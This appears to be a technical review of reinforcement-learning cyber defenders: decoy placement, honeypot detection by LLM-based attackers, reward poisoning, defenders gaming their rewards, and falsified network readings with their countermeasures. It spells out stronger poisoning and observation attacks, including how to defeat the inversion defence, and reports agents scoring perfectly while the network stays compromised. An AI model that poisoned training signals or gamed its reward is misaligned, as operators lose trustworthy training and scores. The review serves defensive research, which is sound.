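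Zhong, Gao and Kunz (*PPO-based Agent Training for Adaptive Decoy Deployment in Cyber Defense*, 2025) tried to fit decoy placement to the type of attacker. Their CybORG network had ten hosts in three subnets, and the defender chose from 36 actions, nine of which deployed decoys. Besides the usual observation, the defender received one number per host: 2 if the attacker had just scanned it, 1 if the attacker had scanned it earlier in the episode, and 0 otherwise. A low total suggests the B-line attacker, which scans little on its way to the critical server, while a high total suggests the Meander attacker.

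During training, the defender earned 5 extra points for placing decoys early and 3 for correctly analysing a compromised host. It lost 2 for placing redundant decoys or restoring a clean machine. It also earned bonuses at the end of an episode for keeping the infrastructure and hosts out of the attacker's control. The table shows the results after 100 steps, where a score closer to zero is better. The two competing agents ranked 11th and 17th on the CAGE 2 leaderboard.

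| Defender | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| New agent with decoys | −36.89 | −16.47 |
| New agent with decoys disabled | −186.99 | −194.89 |
| Scripted agent without decoys | −184.34 | −192.63 |
| Hierarchical PPO, ranked 11th | −15.68 | −29.52 |
| Ensemble of deep Q-networks, ranked 17th | −23.96 | −67.89 |

Decoys clearly mattered in this simulator. Without them, the trained agent did slightly worse than a script. How much they mattered is less certain, because Zhong and colleagues describe disabling the decoys and leaving everything else unchanged. If they did not retrain the agent, it was still following a policy learned with decoys, and an agent trained without decoys from the start might have done better.

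The agent beat both competitors against Meander but lost to both against B-line. Zhong and colleagues explain this as a trade-off, because spreading decoys widely leaves too few at the points a direct attacker must pass. Their own placement figures fit this explanation poorly. Against B-line, the agent placed 42% of its decoys on the critical server and 31% on routers and switches, so almost three-quarters were in the places that matter most for a direct attack. Against Meander, it placed only 18% on the critical server and put 37% on workstations.

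Zhong and colleagues trained separate agents against the two attackers, so the difference in placement is between agents that had each met only one kind of opponent. It isn't evidence that a single agent recognised its attacker and changed its plan.

If a deployed agent did change its plan this way, an attacker could exploit it by making extra scans. Suppose an intruder on a direct route has scanned three hosts, for a total of 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Five unnecessary scans would raise the total to 9 and make the intruder look like an explorer. If the defender then switched to the placement it learned against Meander, it would put fewer new decoys on the critical server. Neither scripted attacker tries this, so we cannot tell from the published scores whether it would work against the agent.

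Game theory is one way to make honeypot placement harder to exploit. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (2026) describes how Sayed and colleagues model placement as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. The defender places honeypots along the routes an attacker could take through the network, and the attacker picks a route. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. This usually requires the defender to randomise where the honeypots go.

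Suppose one route is worth 10 to the attacker and another is worth 5, the defender has one honeypot, and an attacker who meets it gets nothing. If the defender always protects the more valuable route, an attacker who knows this takes the other and gains 5. If the defender instead protects the more valuable route with probability p and the other route the rest of the time, the attacker's expected gains are 10(1 − p) and 5p. These are equal when p is two-thirds, and the attacker then expects 3.33 from either route. A defender trained against a script that always takes the same route has little reason to learn to randomise, because it can stop the attack every time by always protecting that route.

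### Attackers who recognise decoys

Randomising a decoy's location doesn't help if the attacker can recognise it on sight. Simple honeypots often implement network protocols slightly differently from the software they imitate, and *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites research by Vetterl and Clayton that used such differences to identify honeypots. The attacker in CAGE 2 has no way to recognise decoys, but red agents in CAGE 4 may use an action called DiscoverDeception to detect decoy services, according to *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025).

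*Rouxii* (2026) measured how much knowledge of decoys matters to attackers built on language models. Two groups of attackers had the same models, workflow and access to technical clues, and differed only in whether their prompt explained how to interpret the clues. The group given the explanation correctly identified honeypots 97% of the time, compared with 19% for the other.

As a rough calculation, suppose a network has ten real hosts and five decoys, and the attacker picks at random among the hosts it believes are real. If it recognises 19% of the decoys and never mistakes a real host for a decoy, about 29% of its first choices land on a decoy. If it recognises 97%, the share falls to about 1.5%. A placement policy trained in the first situation would rely on alerts that rarely occur in the second. Earlier evidence that decoys slow down people who know about them may therefore not apply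 to automated attackers with good instructions.

In the Leiden University bachelor's thesis *Adversarial Honeypot Detection and Deployment with Reinforcement Learning*, Ouwehand (2026) trained both an attacker and a defender in an abstract simulated network. The attacker probed hosts and labelled each one as real or a honeypot. The defender could disguise honeypots by changing their response times, the services they showed and other traces that attackers look for, but it could not move them.

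On its own, the attacker labelled 91.6% of hosts correctly. Against the trained defender, its accuracy fell to about 77%, and its average number of mistakes per episode rose from 1.85 to 4.10. Both accuracy figures combine real hosts and honeypots, so they don't show what share of honeypots went undetected.

Ouwehand's defender had done much better against a fixed detection rule. The rule found every honeypot when the defender acted at random, but only 18% when it used its trained policy. By another measure, however, the trained defender's honeypots differed more from real hosts than the random defender's did. The trained defender had learned to hide the features that the rule checked and left other differences in place. Training against one detector can therefore produce a disguise that works mainly against that detector.

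The attacker's rewards also affect how readily it labels a host a honeypot. Ouwehand's attacker gained 4 points for a correct label, lost 6 for calling a real host a honeypot and lost 3 for the opposite mistake. On those rewards alone, it should call a host a honeypot only when it is at least 59% sure. An intruder who fears discovery would probably worry more about touching a honeypot than about missing a real target. Swapping the two penalties to reflect this lowers the threshold to 41%. The attacker then avoids more decoys but also leaves more real hosts alone, so a realistic test should include both kinds of attacker.

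Other recent work trains models to build decoys or to decide when to use them. *AgentSnare* (2026) trains a language model to build decoys that keep an automated attacker busy on a website. In its simulation, an existing model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, plays both the attacker and the decoy builder as separate agents. The attacker sends a probe, the decoy builder proposes several decoys, and the simulator samples how the attacker would respond to each. The training data come from many rounds of this exchange. The final evaluation uses different attacking models, which is a sensible guard against decoys that fool only one opponent. *FOE-Dreamer* trains a defender to decide when and where to use real deception tools, including Cowrie, a honeypot that imitates a remote-login server.

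These studies provide most of what is needed for a harder test of decoy placement. Zhong and colleagues trained a defender to place decoys, but against scripted attackers that cannot recognise them. Ouwehand trained against an attacker that can, but kept the honeypots in fixed locations. A combined test would let the defender choose the locations while the attacker learns to recognise decoys and predict where they will be. Suitable opponents are starting to appear, including the attack programs in *Trident* (2026) that learn to abandon suspected decoys in CyberWheel.

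## Simulating corrupted rewards and checking the reward itself

The defenders that learned to place decoys depended on accurate, well-chosen rewards. Corruption is easy to simulate because the gym only has to overwrite some rewards before the agent learns from them. A badly chosen reward is harder to spot because the agent's score still rises during training, as it would with a good one.

### Flipping the sign of a few rewards

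In 2018, Han and colleagues tested corrupted rewards on their network of 32 nodes and 48 links. The defender had 68 possible actions. It could isolate and patch any node, reconnect any node, move the critical server in one of three ways, or do nothing. Three nodes were compromised from the start. Without interference, a double deep Q-network (a variant of DQN that reduces its tendency to overestimate values) learned to isolate four nodes in a fixed order, which saved the server and preserved 21 nodes.

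The attacker could flip the sign of up to 5% of the rewards, turning 0.5 into −0.5, for example. It chose them by looking at the learner's prediction error. For a single experience, the error is

e = r + γ × (estimated value of the next state) − Q(s, a)

Training tries to make the squared error, e², small on average. The gradient of e² with respect to the reward is 2e, which measures how fast the squared error changes as the reward changes. Each time the learner draws a batch of stored experiences, the attack does the following:

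1. It calculates the gradient for every reward in the batch.
2. It rules out rewards that have the same sign as their gradient.
3. Among the rest, it flips the reward whose gradient is largest in absolute size.

Suppose a reward is 0.5 and the error is −0.3. The gradient is −0.6, so the signs differ and the reward qualifies. Flipping it lowers the reward by 1, which moves the error to −1.3 and raises the squared error from 0.09 to 1.69. In general, a flip subtracts 2r from the error, so the squared error changes by

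(e − 2r)² − e² = 4r(r − e)

This is always positive when r and e have opposite signs, so every flip the algorithm makes increases the loss. But the condition is stricter than it needs to be. Han and colleagues write that a flip decreases the loss when the signs match, which is true only if the error is larger than the reward in absolute value. With a reward of 0.5 and an error of 0.3, a flip would move the error to −0.7 and raise the squared error from 0.09 to 0.49, but the algorithm would skip it because the signs match.

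It also ranks candidates by the size of the error alone, although the size of the reward matters too. It would flip a reward of 0.1 with an error of −0.5 before a reward of 0.9 with an error of −0.3, even though the first flip adds 0.24 to the squared error and the second adds 4.32. An engineer repeating the experiment can build a stronger attacker by ranking rewards on 4r(r − e), where r is the reward and e is the error.

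In the experiment, the attacker flipped between one and five rewards per training iteration, within the overall limit of 5%. The learner still learned the best actions, although its loss rose. Han and colleagues report that the attack only delayed training. They say the delay could be significant, but do not give its length. They then falsified the readings of individual nodes, which did far more damage.

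If 5% of each action's rewards have the wrong sign and the flips are spread evenly, every action's average reward falls by a tenth, from r to 0.95r − 0.05r = 0.9r. The best action therefore stays the best, which may explain why the defender recovered.

To change the decision, an attacker has to concentrate the flips. Suppose the best action has an average reward of 0.82, the next best averages 0.70, and the best action accounts for half of all experiences. If the attacker uses the whole 5% on the best action, one in ten of its rewards is flipped and its average falls to 0.656, below the next best action's 0.70. The 2018 attacker tried to increase prediction error without targeting a particular bad decision, so its failure is weak evidence that a cyber defender can tolerate 5% corruption.

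### How much corruption an attacker needs

In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) studied when an attacker can force a learner to adopt a chosen policy by adding an amount δ to the reward at each step. They capped the size of δ and proved that the attack is impossible when the cap is below one threshold and possible when it is above a second, higher threshold.

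They also found that, under mild conditions, attacks that adapt to what the agent has learned so far succeed in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of states, while attacks that don't adapt need exponentially many. The 2018 sign-flipping attack is adaptive because it uses the learner's current errors, so it would be a much harder test than flipping rewards at random.

Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, instead measured the total change to all rewards over training. They showed that some environments resist any attacker whose total change grows more slowly than the number of training episodes, even if the agent uses an ordinary learning algorithm. Their proof covers linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features. The attacker leaves the rewards for its preferred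 behaviour unchanged and tries to make every alternative look worse. Solving an optimisation problem gives the largest margin the attacker can create, and the attack is feasible only if that margin is positive.

A one-step example shows how an environment can resist corrupted rewards. Suppose each action's reward is its feature multiplied by a shared weight, whose true value is 0.8. Waiting has a feature of 0.5 and earns 0.4, while restoring has a feature of 1 and earns 0.8. An attacker who wants the agent to wait can report a false reward of 0.3 for restoring. But each time the agent waits, it receives the true reward of 0.4, which moves its estimate of the weight back towards 0.8 and makes restoring look better again. If the agent learned a separate value for each action, the rewards from waiting would not correct the false 0.3, and the attack would work.

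Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues applied their test to approximations of standard reinforcement learning benchmarks, and it distinguished the environments that were easy to poison from those that were hard. They caution that a result for the approximation may not hold for the original environment. The guarantee would also give little protection against the 2018 attack. If an attacker flips 5% of rewards throughout training, the total change grows in proportion to the number of episodes, and the guarantee covers only attacks whose total change grows more slowly.

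### Defending the reward

The simplest defence is to combine rewards from several sources. An engineer might run the same action in several copies of the simulator and average the rewards. If the true reward is 0.82 and the attacker flips its sign in one of three copies, the average falls to 0.27, but the median is still 0.82. A median tolerates corruption as long as the attacker controls fewer than half of the copies, but neither method helps if every copy runs the same tampered code.

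Another option is to make the learner less sensitive to surprising rewards. The Huber loss, for example, grows linearly rather than quadratically once the error passes a threshold, so a single bad reward has less influence. It protects best against extreme values, but a flipped reward may look ordinary. A reward of −0.5, for instance, is normal in a network where the defender sometimes loses. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1, as DQN does, would leave it unchanged.

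Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker changes the rewards as little as possible while making a target policy the best by a set margin. Their defence uses the trace this leaves, since any action that the attacker had to make less rewarding ends up exactly that margin behind the target.

Suppose a poisoned reward table gives 0.5 for waiting, 0.4 for restoring and 0.1 for isolating, and the agent knows that the margin is 0.1. Restoring is exactly 0.1 behind waiting, so the attacker may have lowered it and raised waiting by the same amount, x. The true rewards would then be 0.4 + x for restoring and 0.5 − x for waiting. The agent doesn't know x, but if it waits half the time and restores the other half, it earns 0.45 on average whatever x is. If x is 0.3, an agent that trusts the table and always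 waits earns only 0.2.

The full method does this calculation over all states and picks the policy with the best worst case. In a test problem with four states, the undefended agent scored −0.42 under the true rewards and the defended agent scored 0.03, compared with 0.34 for the best possible policy. The defence is hard to use on a network because it needs a list of every state, and the 80 bits in the 2018 experiment allow about 10²⁴ combinations. It also depends on the attacker making the smallest sufficient change, so an attacker who changes more than necessary could hide the trace.

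Engineers can also protect the reward channel by calculating rewards on a separate machine, restricting who can write to the training server, and recalculating a sample of rewards from the original simulator records. If an attacker has flipped 5% of the rewards, a random check of 60 has a 95% chance of finding at least one flipped reward. The check must cover the batches that the learner actually uses, because the 2018 attack changes rewards after the learner has drawn them from memory. If a compromised host on a live network reports itself clean, the reward is wrong from the start, and recalculation won't reveal the error.

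There is little evidence that these defences work for cyber defenders. Banihashem and colleagues used small abstract problems. Han and colleagues trained a network defender, but they tested their countermeasure against falsified node readings, not flipped rewards. Before relying on any of these defences, an engineer should run the sign-flipping attack, including the version that concentrates on the best action, with and without the defence.

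### Sparse rewards against dense ones

A reward that has not been corrupted can still train an agent to behave in the wrong way. Hicks and colleagues point out that assigning numbers to states and actions can give very different events the same value, such as restoring a user's machine and restoring an operational server. Based on the CAGE 2 penalties alone, restoring a user machine is worthwhile only if the intruder would otherwise hold it for more than ten steps, even though the intruder needs user machines to reach the servers.

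Bates and colleagues tested whether simpler rewards avoid this problem. They compared dense rewards, like the one in CAGE 2, with sparse rewards, which are zero except in a few situations. The tests used Yawning Titan, an abstract gym that represents a network as connected nodes, and MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2 with some bugs removed. They trained 25 agents for each combination of reward and settings, and evaluated them over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

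To compare agents trained on different rewards, they needed a measure that didn't depend on any of those rewards. They counted compromised machines both during and at the end of each step and kept the larger number. They measured risk by averaging this score over the worst 5% of cases, a statistic called conditional value at risk.

The best-performing reward in Yawning Titan was +1 when no machine was compromised and −1 when all of them were. Agents trained on it averaged 2.00 compromised machines per step across networks of 2 to 50 nodes. Agents that received only the +1 averaged 2.69. A dense penalty of 1 for each compromised machine gave 6.29, and adding penalties for the defender's actions gave 6.21. The −1 alone gave the worst result, 10.29. That penalty applies only when every machine is compromised, so the defender has less to learn from as it improves.

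The results in MiniCAGE were much closer. The table covers agents trained with PPO. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Reward | Compromised machines per step | Worst 5% | Impacts on the operational server per episode | Restores per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if no machine is compromised and the attacker is still in the user subnet | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 | 66 |
| −1 for each Impact | 2.77 | 3.64 | 4.93 | 29 |
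| Both of the above | 1.35 | 2.93 | 2.56 | 75 |
| Standard CAGE 2 reward | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 | 86 |

Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards produce more effective agents with lower-risk policies. Agents trained on sparse rewards do perform better on average in both gyms, though only slightly in MiniCAGE. Their policies are lower-risk in Yawning Titan but not in MiniCAGE, where the standard reward gives the best results in the worst 5% of cases and by far the fewest Impacts, in which the attacker disrupts the operational server. Agents trained on the sparse +1 reward allowed about nine times as many Impacts, and adding an explicit penalty for Impact raised their average from 0.28 to 2.56.

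The agents also defended different parts of the network. Those trained on the +1 used 63 of their 66 restores on user machines and kept the attacker near its starting point, so that it gained privileged access to enterprise hosts only 1.3 times per episode. Those trained on the standard reward used 57 of their 86 restores on enterprise hosts, and the attacker gained privileged access there 21.8 times. Bates and colleagues suggest that this second strategy may keep the attacker stuck near its target, and they consider it untenable for real defence. A company that stores customer data on its enterprise hosts would agree, but one that cares most about keeping a factory running might still prefer it.

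The advantage of sparse rewards does not come from their being positive. In a ten-node version of Yawning Titan, Bates and colleagues subtracted 1 from the sparse reward, so the agent received 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise. The agent still found the best policy in all 25 runs when the attacker always moved first. A dense reward that gave points for each clean machine did about as badly as one that subtracted points for each compromised machine.

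Sparse rewards seem to work here because every episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network, so the agent earns the reward from the beginning and learns to keep it. Hicks and colleagues recommend sparse rewards for the same reason, but two researchers worked on both papers, so this isn't independent support. A real network doesn't provide this starting point, because nobody can be certain that it is clean.

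### Rewards written by a language model

Choosing a reward by hand takes expert time, and Mukherjee and colleagues asked whether a language model could do it. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a description of CyberWheel and its standard reward file, then asked it to make the attacker more aggressive or stealthier and the defender more proactive.

The model's first proactive reward gave the defender points for every decoy. After the researchers asked it to penalise decoys, it wrote a second version that deducted 5 points for placing one and 5 for doing nothing, plus small recurring penalties for both. For the attacker, the model changed how much each attack counted in the defender's reward. An Impact was worth 50 points in the standard file, 150 plus 50 on every later step in the aggressive version, and 15 plus the same recurring 50 in the stealthy version.

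Mukherjee and colleagues trained a defender for each of the nine combinations on a network of 15 hosts, then ran each defender for 50 episodes of 100 steps. The table gives the number of steps the defender held out before the first Impact in 95% of episodes, so higher is better.

| Defender's reward | Standard attack values | Stealthy attack values | Aggressive attack values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15 | 13 | 10 |
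| Proactive, decoys earn points | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Proactive, decoys cost points | 11 | 18 | 15 |

Rewarding the defender for placing decoys was never the best choice. When trained with aggressive attack values, the defender that earned points for decoys used 39.5% of its actions before the first Impact to place them, compared with 22.4% for the defender that lost points for them. Even so, its first Impact came three steps earlier.

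Mukherjee and colleagues recommend using the standard defender against a standard attacker and switching to the version with costly decoys against a stealthy or aggressive one. Their experiment doesn't support this, because all nine defenders faced the same attacker, which followed the same script each time. The labels "stealthy" and "aggressive" refer only to the numbers in the defender's reward. The defender that held out for 18 steps did best against this attacker.

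Even that ranking is uncertain, because the worst 5% of 50 episodes is only two or three episodes, and a few lucky or unlucky runs could change the order. The study shows that a language model can write a usable reward, and that a human instruction to include costs improved the result in two of the three comparisons. The researchers never gave the model the results and asked it to revise its numbers, so the study doesn't show whether it can tell a good reward from a bad one.

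### Signs that a defender is gaming its reward

A high score may only mean that the agent has learned to collect points. Hicks and colleagues therefore recommend measuring what happens in the network, including which hosts the attacker reaches and how often the defender uses each action. They also recommend training several agents from different random starting points, because a single agent may do well by luck.

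An independent count of compromised machines is a useful check on the reward. In one version of Yawning Titan, the attacker moved before the defender in every step. Agents trained on the sparse +1 reward earned the maximum 100 points, yet the attacker took over a machine in about 90% of the steps. The defender restored the machine before the gym calculated the reward, so the points didn't reflect the intrusion. When the defender moved first, it earned 93.5 points but averaged about 0.3 compromised machines per step instead of 0.9.

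In the same experiment, the agents with the perfect score chose Restore at all 100 steps. When they moved first, they placed a decoy at 99 of the 100 steps. A one-line script could do either, so engineers should compare a trained agent with scripts that repeat a single action. If a script does as well, the task is too easy to show that the agent has learned to recognise an attack. Constant restoring would also badly disrupt work in a real company, but a score that counts only compromised machines leaves out that disruption.

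Changing the order of moves is another good test, since real attackers don't take turns. When Bates and colleagues randomised the order for training and evaluation, the average number of compromised machines rose from 0.9 to 6.9 with the sparse +1 reward and from 5.7 to 13.2 with the dense reward with action penalties. With 50 nodes, an average of 18 machines were compromised even under the best of the five rewards.

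Running the defender without an attacker takes almost no effort and can expose rewards that favour activity for its own sake. Under the reward that gave 20 points for each decoy and 2 more on every later step, an agent that placed one decoy at each of 100 steps would collect 2,000 points for placing them and another 9,900 from the later steps. In CAGE 2, by contrast, the best possible score without an attacker is zero, and every unnecessary Restore lowers it.

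Engineers can also score each agent with the rewards used to train the others. Bates and colleagues did this with the standard CAGE 2 reward. The agents trained on it had the best mean score, −0.99 per step, compared with −1.37 for those trained on the sparse +1 reward. But the sparse agents had the better median, −0.97 compared with −1.09. A mean this far below the median means that an agent usually does well but sometimes fails badly, and reporting only one of the two figures would hide this.

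## Training on falsified network readings

Han and colleagues trained a network defender in 2018. Flipping a few rewards only delayed it, but falsifying the readings of a few nodes made it learn a much worse policy. One response is to falsify readings deliberately during training, so that the agent learns to act well despite false readings. Another is to correct the falsified readings before the agent learns from them. Most research on both approaches uses video games and simulated robots, and some of its assumptions don't hold on a computer network.

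### Searching for the worst reading

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a common framework for this problem, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. The network is in a true state s, but the attacker shows the agent a reading μ(s), chosen from a permitted set N(s). The agent acts on the false reading, while its reward and the next state depend on the true one. The aim is to find the policy π that achieves

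max over π of ( min over μ of E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] ), where aₜ is drawn from π(a | μ(sₜ)) and μ(sₜ) is in N(sₜ)

The minimum is the inner problem and the maximum is the outer one. In a simulator, training alternates between them:

1. The simulator computes the true state.
2. In the inner step, the policy stays fixed while a search goes through N(s) for the reading that would cost the defender most.
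3. The agent acts on that reading, and the simulator works out the reward and next state from the true state.
4. In the outer step, the learning algorithm updates the policy to earn more under such readings. The search then starts again, because the new policy has different weaknesses.

Finding the exact worst reading would require playing out the rest of the episode for every candidate, so practical methods use simpler criteria. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes two such methods. One picks the reading that makes the agent most likely to take its worst action. The other, an earlier method by Behzadan and Munir, picks readings that maximise the learner's prediction error and periodically adds them to a DQN's experience memory.

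*Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier evidence that simple adversarial training can make learning unstable and lower the agent's performance.

### What changes when a reading is 0 or 1

For images, N(s) usually contains every version of the image in which no pixel has changed by more than a small amount, such as 5 brightness levels out of 255. The gradient of the network's output shows which way to change each pixel, so an attacker can adjust the whole image at once.

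A host reading is either 0 or 1, so the limit has to apply to the number of changed readings instead. The gradient is also less useful, because it describes the effect of a tiny change and a reading can only switch between 0 and 1. Han and colleagues ruled out gradient-based attacks for this reason and tried flipping nodes one at a time.

The number of tests needed to cover every combination of false readings grows quickly. If 10 of 100 hosts are compromised and the attacker can create up to two false negatives and two false positives, there are 229,376 possible readings. Flipping each host's reading one at a time takes only 100 tests, but it can miss a pair of false readings that do harm only together.

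A slightly darker photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign, so the right action is the same. But changing one host from clean to compromised in a network reading gives exactly the reading that a real intrusion on that host would produce, and a real intrusion calls for a different action.

Some methods train a network to choose the same action for similar inputs. If two inputs count as similar whenever they differ in the reported status of a single host, a defender that fully met this requirement would ignore the first genuine alert. To avoid this, the inputs in N(s), the set treated as similar to s, should differ from s only in reports that the threat model lets the attacker falsify. The agent also needs independent evidence to check those reports.

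### The 2018 attack and its countermeasure

In the 2018 experiments, the attacker could create one false negative and one false positive per step. Against the double deep Q-network, it chose them as follows:

1. Starting from the true next state, find the action a′ that the learner currently values most.
2. Flip each node's reading in turn and record the value that the learner then gives to a′.
3. Keep the false negative and the false positive that lower this value most, and send the learner a reading that contains both.

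Against A3C, the attack lowered the probability of a′ instead. Han and colleagues also tried pushing the learner towards a particular bad action, but this worked less well than steering it away from a good one.

Without interference, the two defenders preserved 21 and 20 of the 32 nodes. When the attacker could inspect the model and falsify any node, the averages fell to 3.3 for the double deep Q-network and 4.9 for A3C. Restricting the attacker to two possible false positives and two possible false negatives weakened the attack, mainly because of the limit on false negatives, but the defenders still preserved less than half as many nodes as they did without an attack. The attack still did damage when limited to the first three steps of each episode.

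The procedure looks a lot like adversarial training, but the learner ended up with a bad policy, which fits the evidence that simple adversarial training can backfire. Engineers running it on purpose would have some advantages, because they could start with a few falsifications, mix in clean episodes and keep the rewards accurate.

Rewards need care to keep them accurate when readings are falsified. Han and colleagues call the reward that accompanies a falsified reading r′ but do not specify whether it is calculated from the true state or from the readings. If a simulator used the readings, false negatives would raise the reward, as they can on a live network.

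Han and colleagues' countermeasure raises any positive reward r to 1.05r, up to a maximum of 1, unless the agent chose the action at random. For example, a reward of 0.70 becomes 0.735. They reason that the agent's preferred action is probably still the right one when poisoning begins, so a small bonus encourages the agent to keep choosing it. They call this adversarial training, although it doesn't add any falsified readings.

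They tested this on the double deep Q-network, against an attacker who could inspect the model but falsify only the four listed nodes. They report that training became "much less vulnerable" but call the results preliminary, and they show the improvement in a chart without stating its size. The bonus did not stop the agent from learning the best actions when there was no attack.

The method gives the bonus to whichever action the agent currently prefers, so if the attacker has already misled the agent, the bonus strengthens the mistake. The method should help most when the agent has learned a good policy before the attack starts.

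### Reversing the falsification

In 2019, Han and colleagues moved to their 100-node network and report that the reward bonus did not work well there. The attacker could see either 34 or 51 of the nodes and used a surrogate double deep Q-network to choose false readings for both kinds of defender. Without an attack, the best policies preserved 92 nodes in the 34-node case and 82 in the 51-node case.

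The inversion defence is a new countermeasure for identifying which readings the attacker changed. Because the attacker flips readings to make the best action look worse, the defender looks for flips that make it look better.

In an invented example, host A is compromised, hosts B and C are clean, and the defender can isolate one of the three. The table gives the value that the defender's network assigns to each action under each reading.

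| Hosts reported compromised | Isolate A | Isolate B | Isolate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the truth) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| none | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| A and B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| A and C | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B and C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The attacker wants to stop the defender from isolating A. The only possible false negative is A itself. For the false positive, reporting B lowers the value of isolating A to 0.6, while reporting C lowers it only to 0.7, so the attacker chooses B. The defender therefore receives a reading in which only B is compromised, and the inversion defence does the following:

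1. It finds the best action for the reading it received, which is to isolate A (0.4, compared with 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C).
2. It looks for a false positive. B is the only host reported compromised, so it marks B as the suspect.
3. It looks for a false negative. Changing A to compromised raises the value of isolating A to 0.6, while changing C gives 0.3, so it marks A.
4. It flips both suspects. The corrected reading says that only A is compromised, which is the truth.

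The learner then trains on the corrected experience, alone or alongside the experience it received. The defender doesn't need to know which nodes the attacker can see or falsify, because it checks all of them, but it has to guess how many false readings to look for.

### Does the correction find the right action?

The defence worked in the example because the false reading did not change the defender's preferred action. If the network had valued isolating B at 0.7 instead of 0.3 when B alone appeared compromised, the defence would have started with the wrong action, isolating B. It would still flip B to clean, but it would then choose its next change by comparing the values of isolating B. That value is 0.5 if it changes A and 0.6 if it changes C, so it would mark C as compromised. Given this reading, the defender would isolate C, and the intruder on A would remain hidden.

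The exact reversal that Han and colleagues describe requires the action that the attacker targeted. If the defence were given that action, isolating A, it would recover the true reading in this case too. But the published algorithm takes the action from the reading it received, which the attacker may already have falsified. The defence is therefore least reliable when the attack has changed the defender's choice of action.

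The defence can correct a reading wrongly even when the action is right. If the value of isolating A were 0.65 when B and C appeared compromised, the defence would mark C instead of A, because 0.65 is higher than 0.6. The search picks the reading that gives an action the highest value, which may not be the true reading.

A related flaw in the attack is that it lowers the value of the best action without checking whether the defender would choose a different one. In the original example, it reported B, and the defender would still have isolated A. Reporting C would have made the defender isolate C, whose true value is only 0.2. A stronger attacker would check which action each false reading leads to, then choose the reading whose action has the lowest value in the true state. It would also exploit the inversion defence's weakness by deliberately changing the action from which the defence starts.

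Despite this, the defence helped considerably against Han and colleagues' strongest attack, in which the attacker saw 51 nodes and added two false positives and two false negatives per step. It cut the share of experiments that ended with the critical server compromised from almost 100% to less than 30% on average. The defence helped whether it looked for one, two or three false readings of each kind.

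One possible reason is that the attacker chose its falsifications using a surrogate trained on half the network. The falsifications may often have lowered the value of the defender's best action without changing which action the defender chose. Han and colleagues don't report how often the correction recovered the true state. An engineer repeating the experiment could measure this easily, because the simulator tracks the true state. The engineer could also count separately the steps on which the attack changed the defender's preferred action.

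Without an attack, the defended agents still learned the best policy in most cases, and the exceptions among the double deep Q-networks preserved only one node fewer. This is better than the defence's design would suggest, because the algorithm compares possible corrections only with one another, not with the reading it received, and so alters readings even when they are correct.

In the three-host example, if the defender received the true reading, the algorithm would change A to clean and C to compromised, and the defender would isolate C. A simple fix is to flip a host's status only if doing so raises the value of the preferred action. Isolating A has a value of 0.9, and every flip lowers it, so the algorithm would leave the true reading unchanged. The fix would still allow both corrections in the successful example.

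Han and colleagues report that the defence's main drawback is significantly slower training, because it tests every node for each experience. On their network that means 100 tests, whereas an attacker limited to eight possible false positives and two possible false negatives needs only ten. They suggest checking only the most important nodes, which would be faster but would require the defender to predict where an attacker will interfere.

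Another way to reverse false readings is to train a separate network to clean them. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) reports that a denoiser trained on two kinds of attack worked surprisingly well when tested on four. This avoids guessing the suppressed action, but the denoiser still needs some pattern that distinguishes false readings from true ones.

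### Training to limit the damage

Belaire and colleagues take another approach. Their agent tries to avoid actions that would turn out badly if the reading were false. They define regret as the difference between the value of a policy without an attacker and its value with one:

regret = V(without falsification) − V(with falsification)

The ideal policy would minimise the largest regret that any permitted attacker could cause. This is hard to compute, so they use an approximation that adds up the possible loss at each step. For reading z and action a, the loss at one step is

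R(z, a) − min over s in N(z) of R(s, a)

which is the reward if the reading is true minus the lowest reward if it is false. Here is an invented case in which a host reports itself clean:

| Action | Reward if the host is clean | Reward if it is compromised | Worst reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −10 | −10 | 10 |
| Restore the host | −1 | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Shut down the subnet | −4 | −4 | −4 | 0 |

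A maximin defender, which picks the action with the highest worst-case reward, would restore the host. A defender that only minimised regret would shut down the subnet, because that action is equally bad in both cases.

Belaire and colleagues recognise that minimising regret can make an agent too cautious, so their Q-learning version scores actions by value − β × regret, where β sets the level of caution. With β = 0.5, waiting scores −5, restoring −1.5 and shutting down the subnet −4. Restoring scores best, but their method only lets the agent choose between the action with the highest value (waiting) and the one with the lowest regret (shutting down the subnet), so the agent would shut down the subnet. A cyber defender with many moderate options should be free to consider all of them.

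The approximation could also miss delayed damage. It calculates future steps as if the current reading were true, so it leaves out what a hidden intruder would do next. In the earlier three-step example, it would assign zero regret to ignoring the intruder at the first step.

Belaire and colleagues built three agents. RAD-DRN adapts Q-learning, RAD-PPO adapts PPO, and RAD-CHT responds to a series of simulated attackers. The first two train without falsified readings. The table shows average scores on a simulated highway, where a separate attacker learned to mislead each agent by slightly shifting the apparent position of a nearby vehicle.

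| Agent | No attack | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 24.91 | 3.68 |
| Ordinary PPO | 22.80 | 13.63 |
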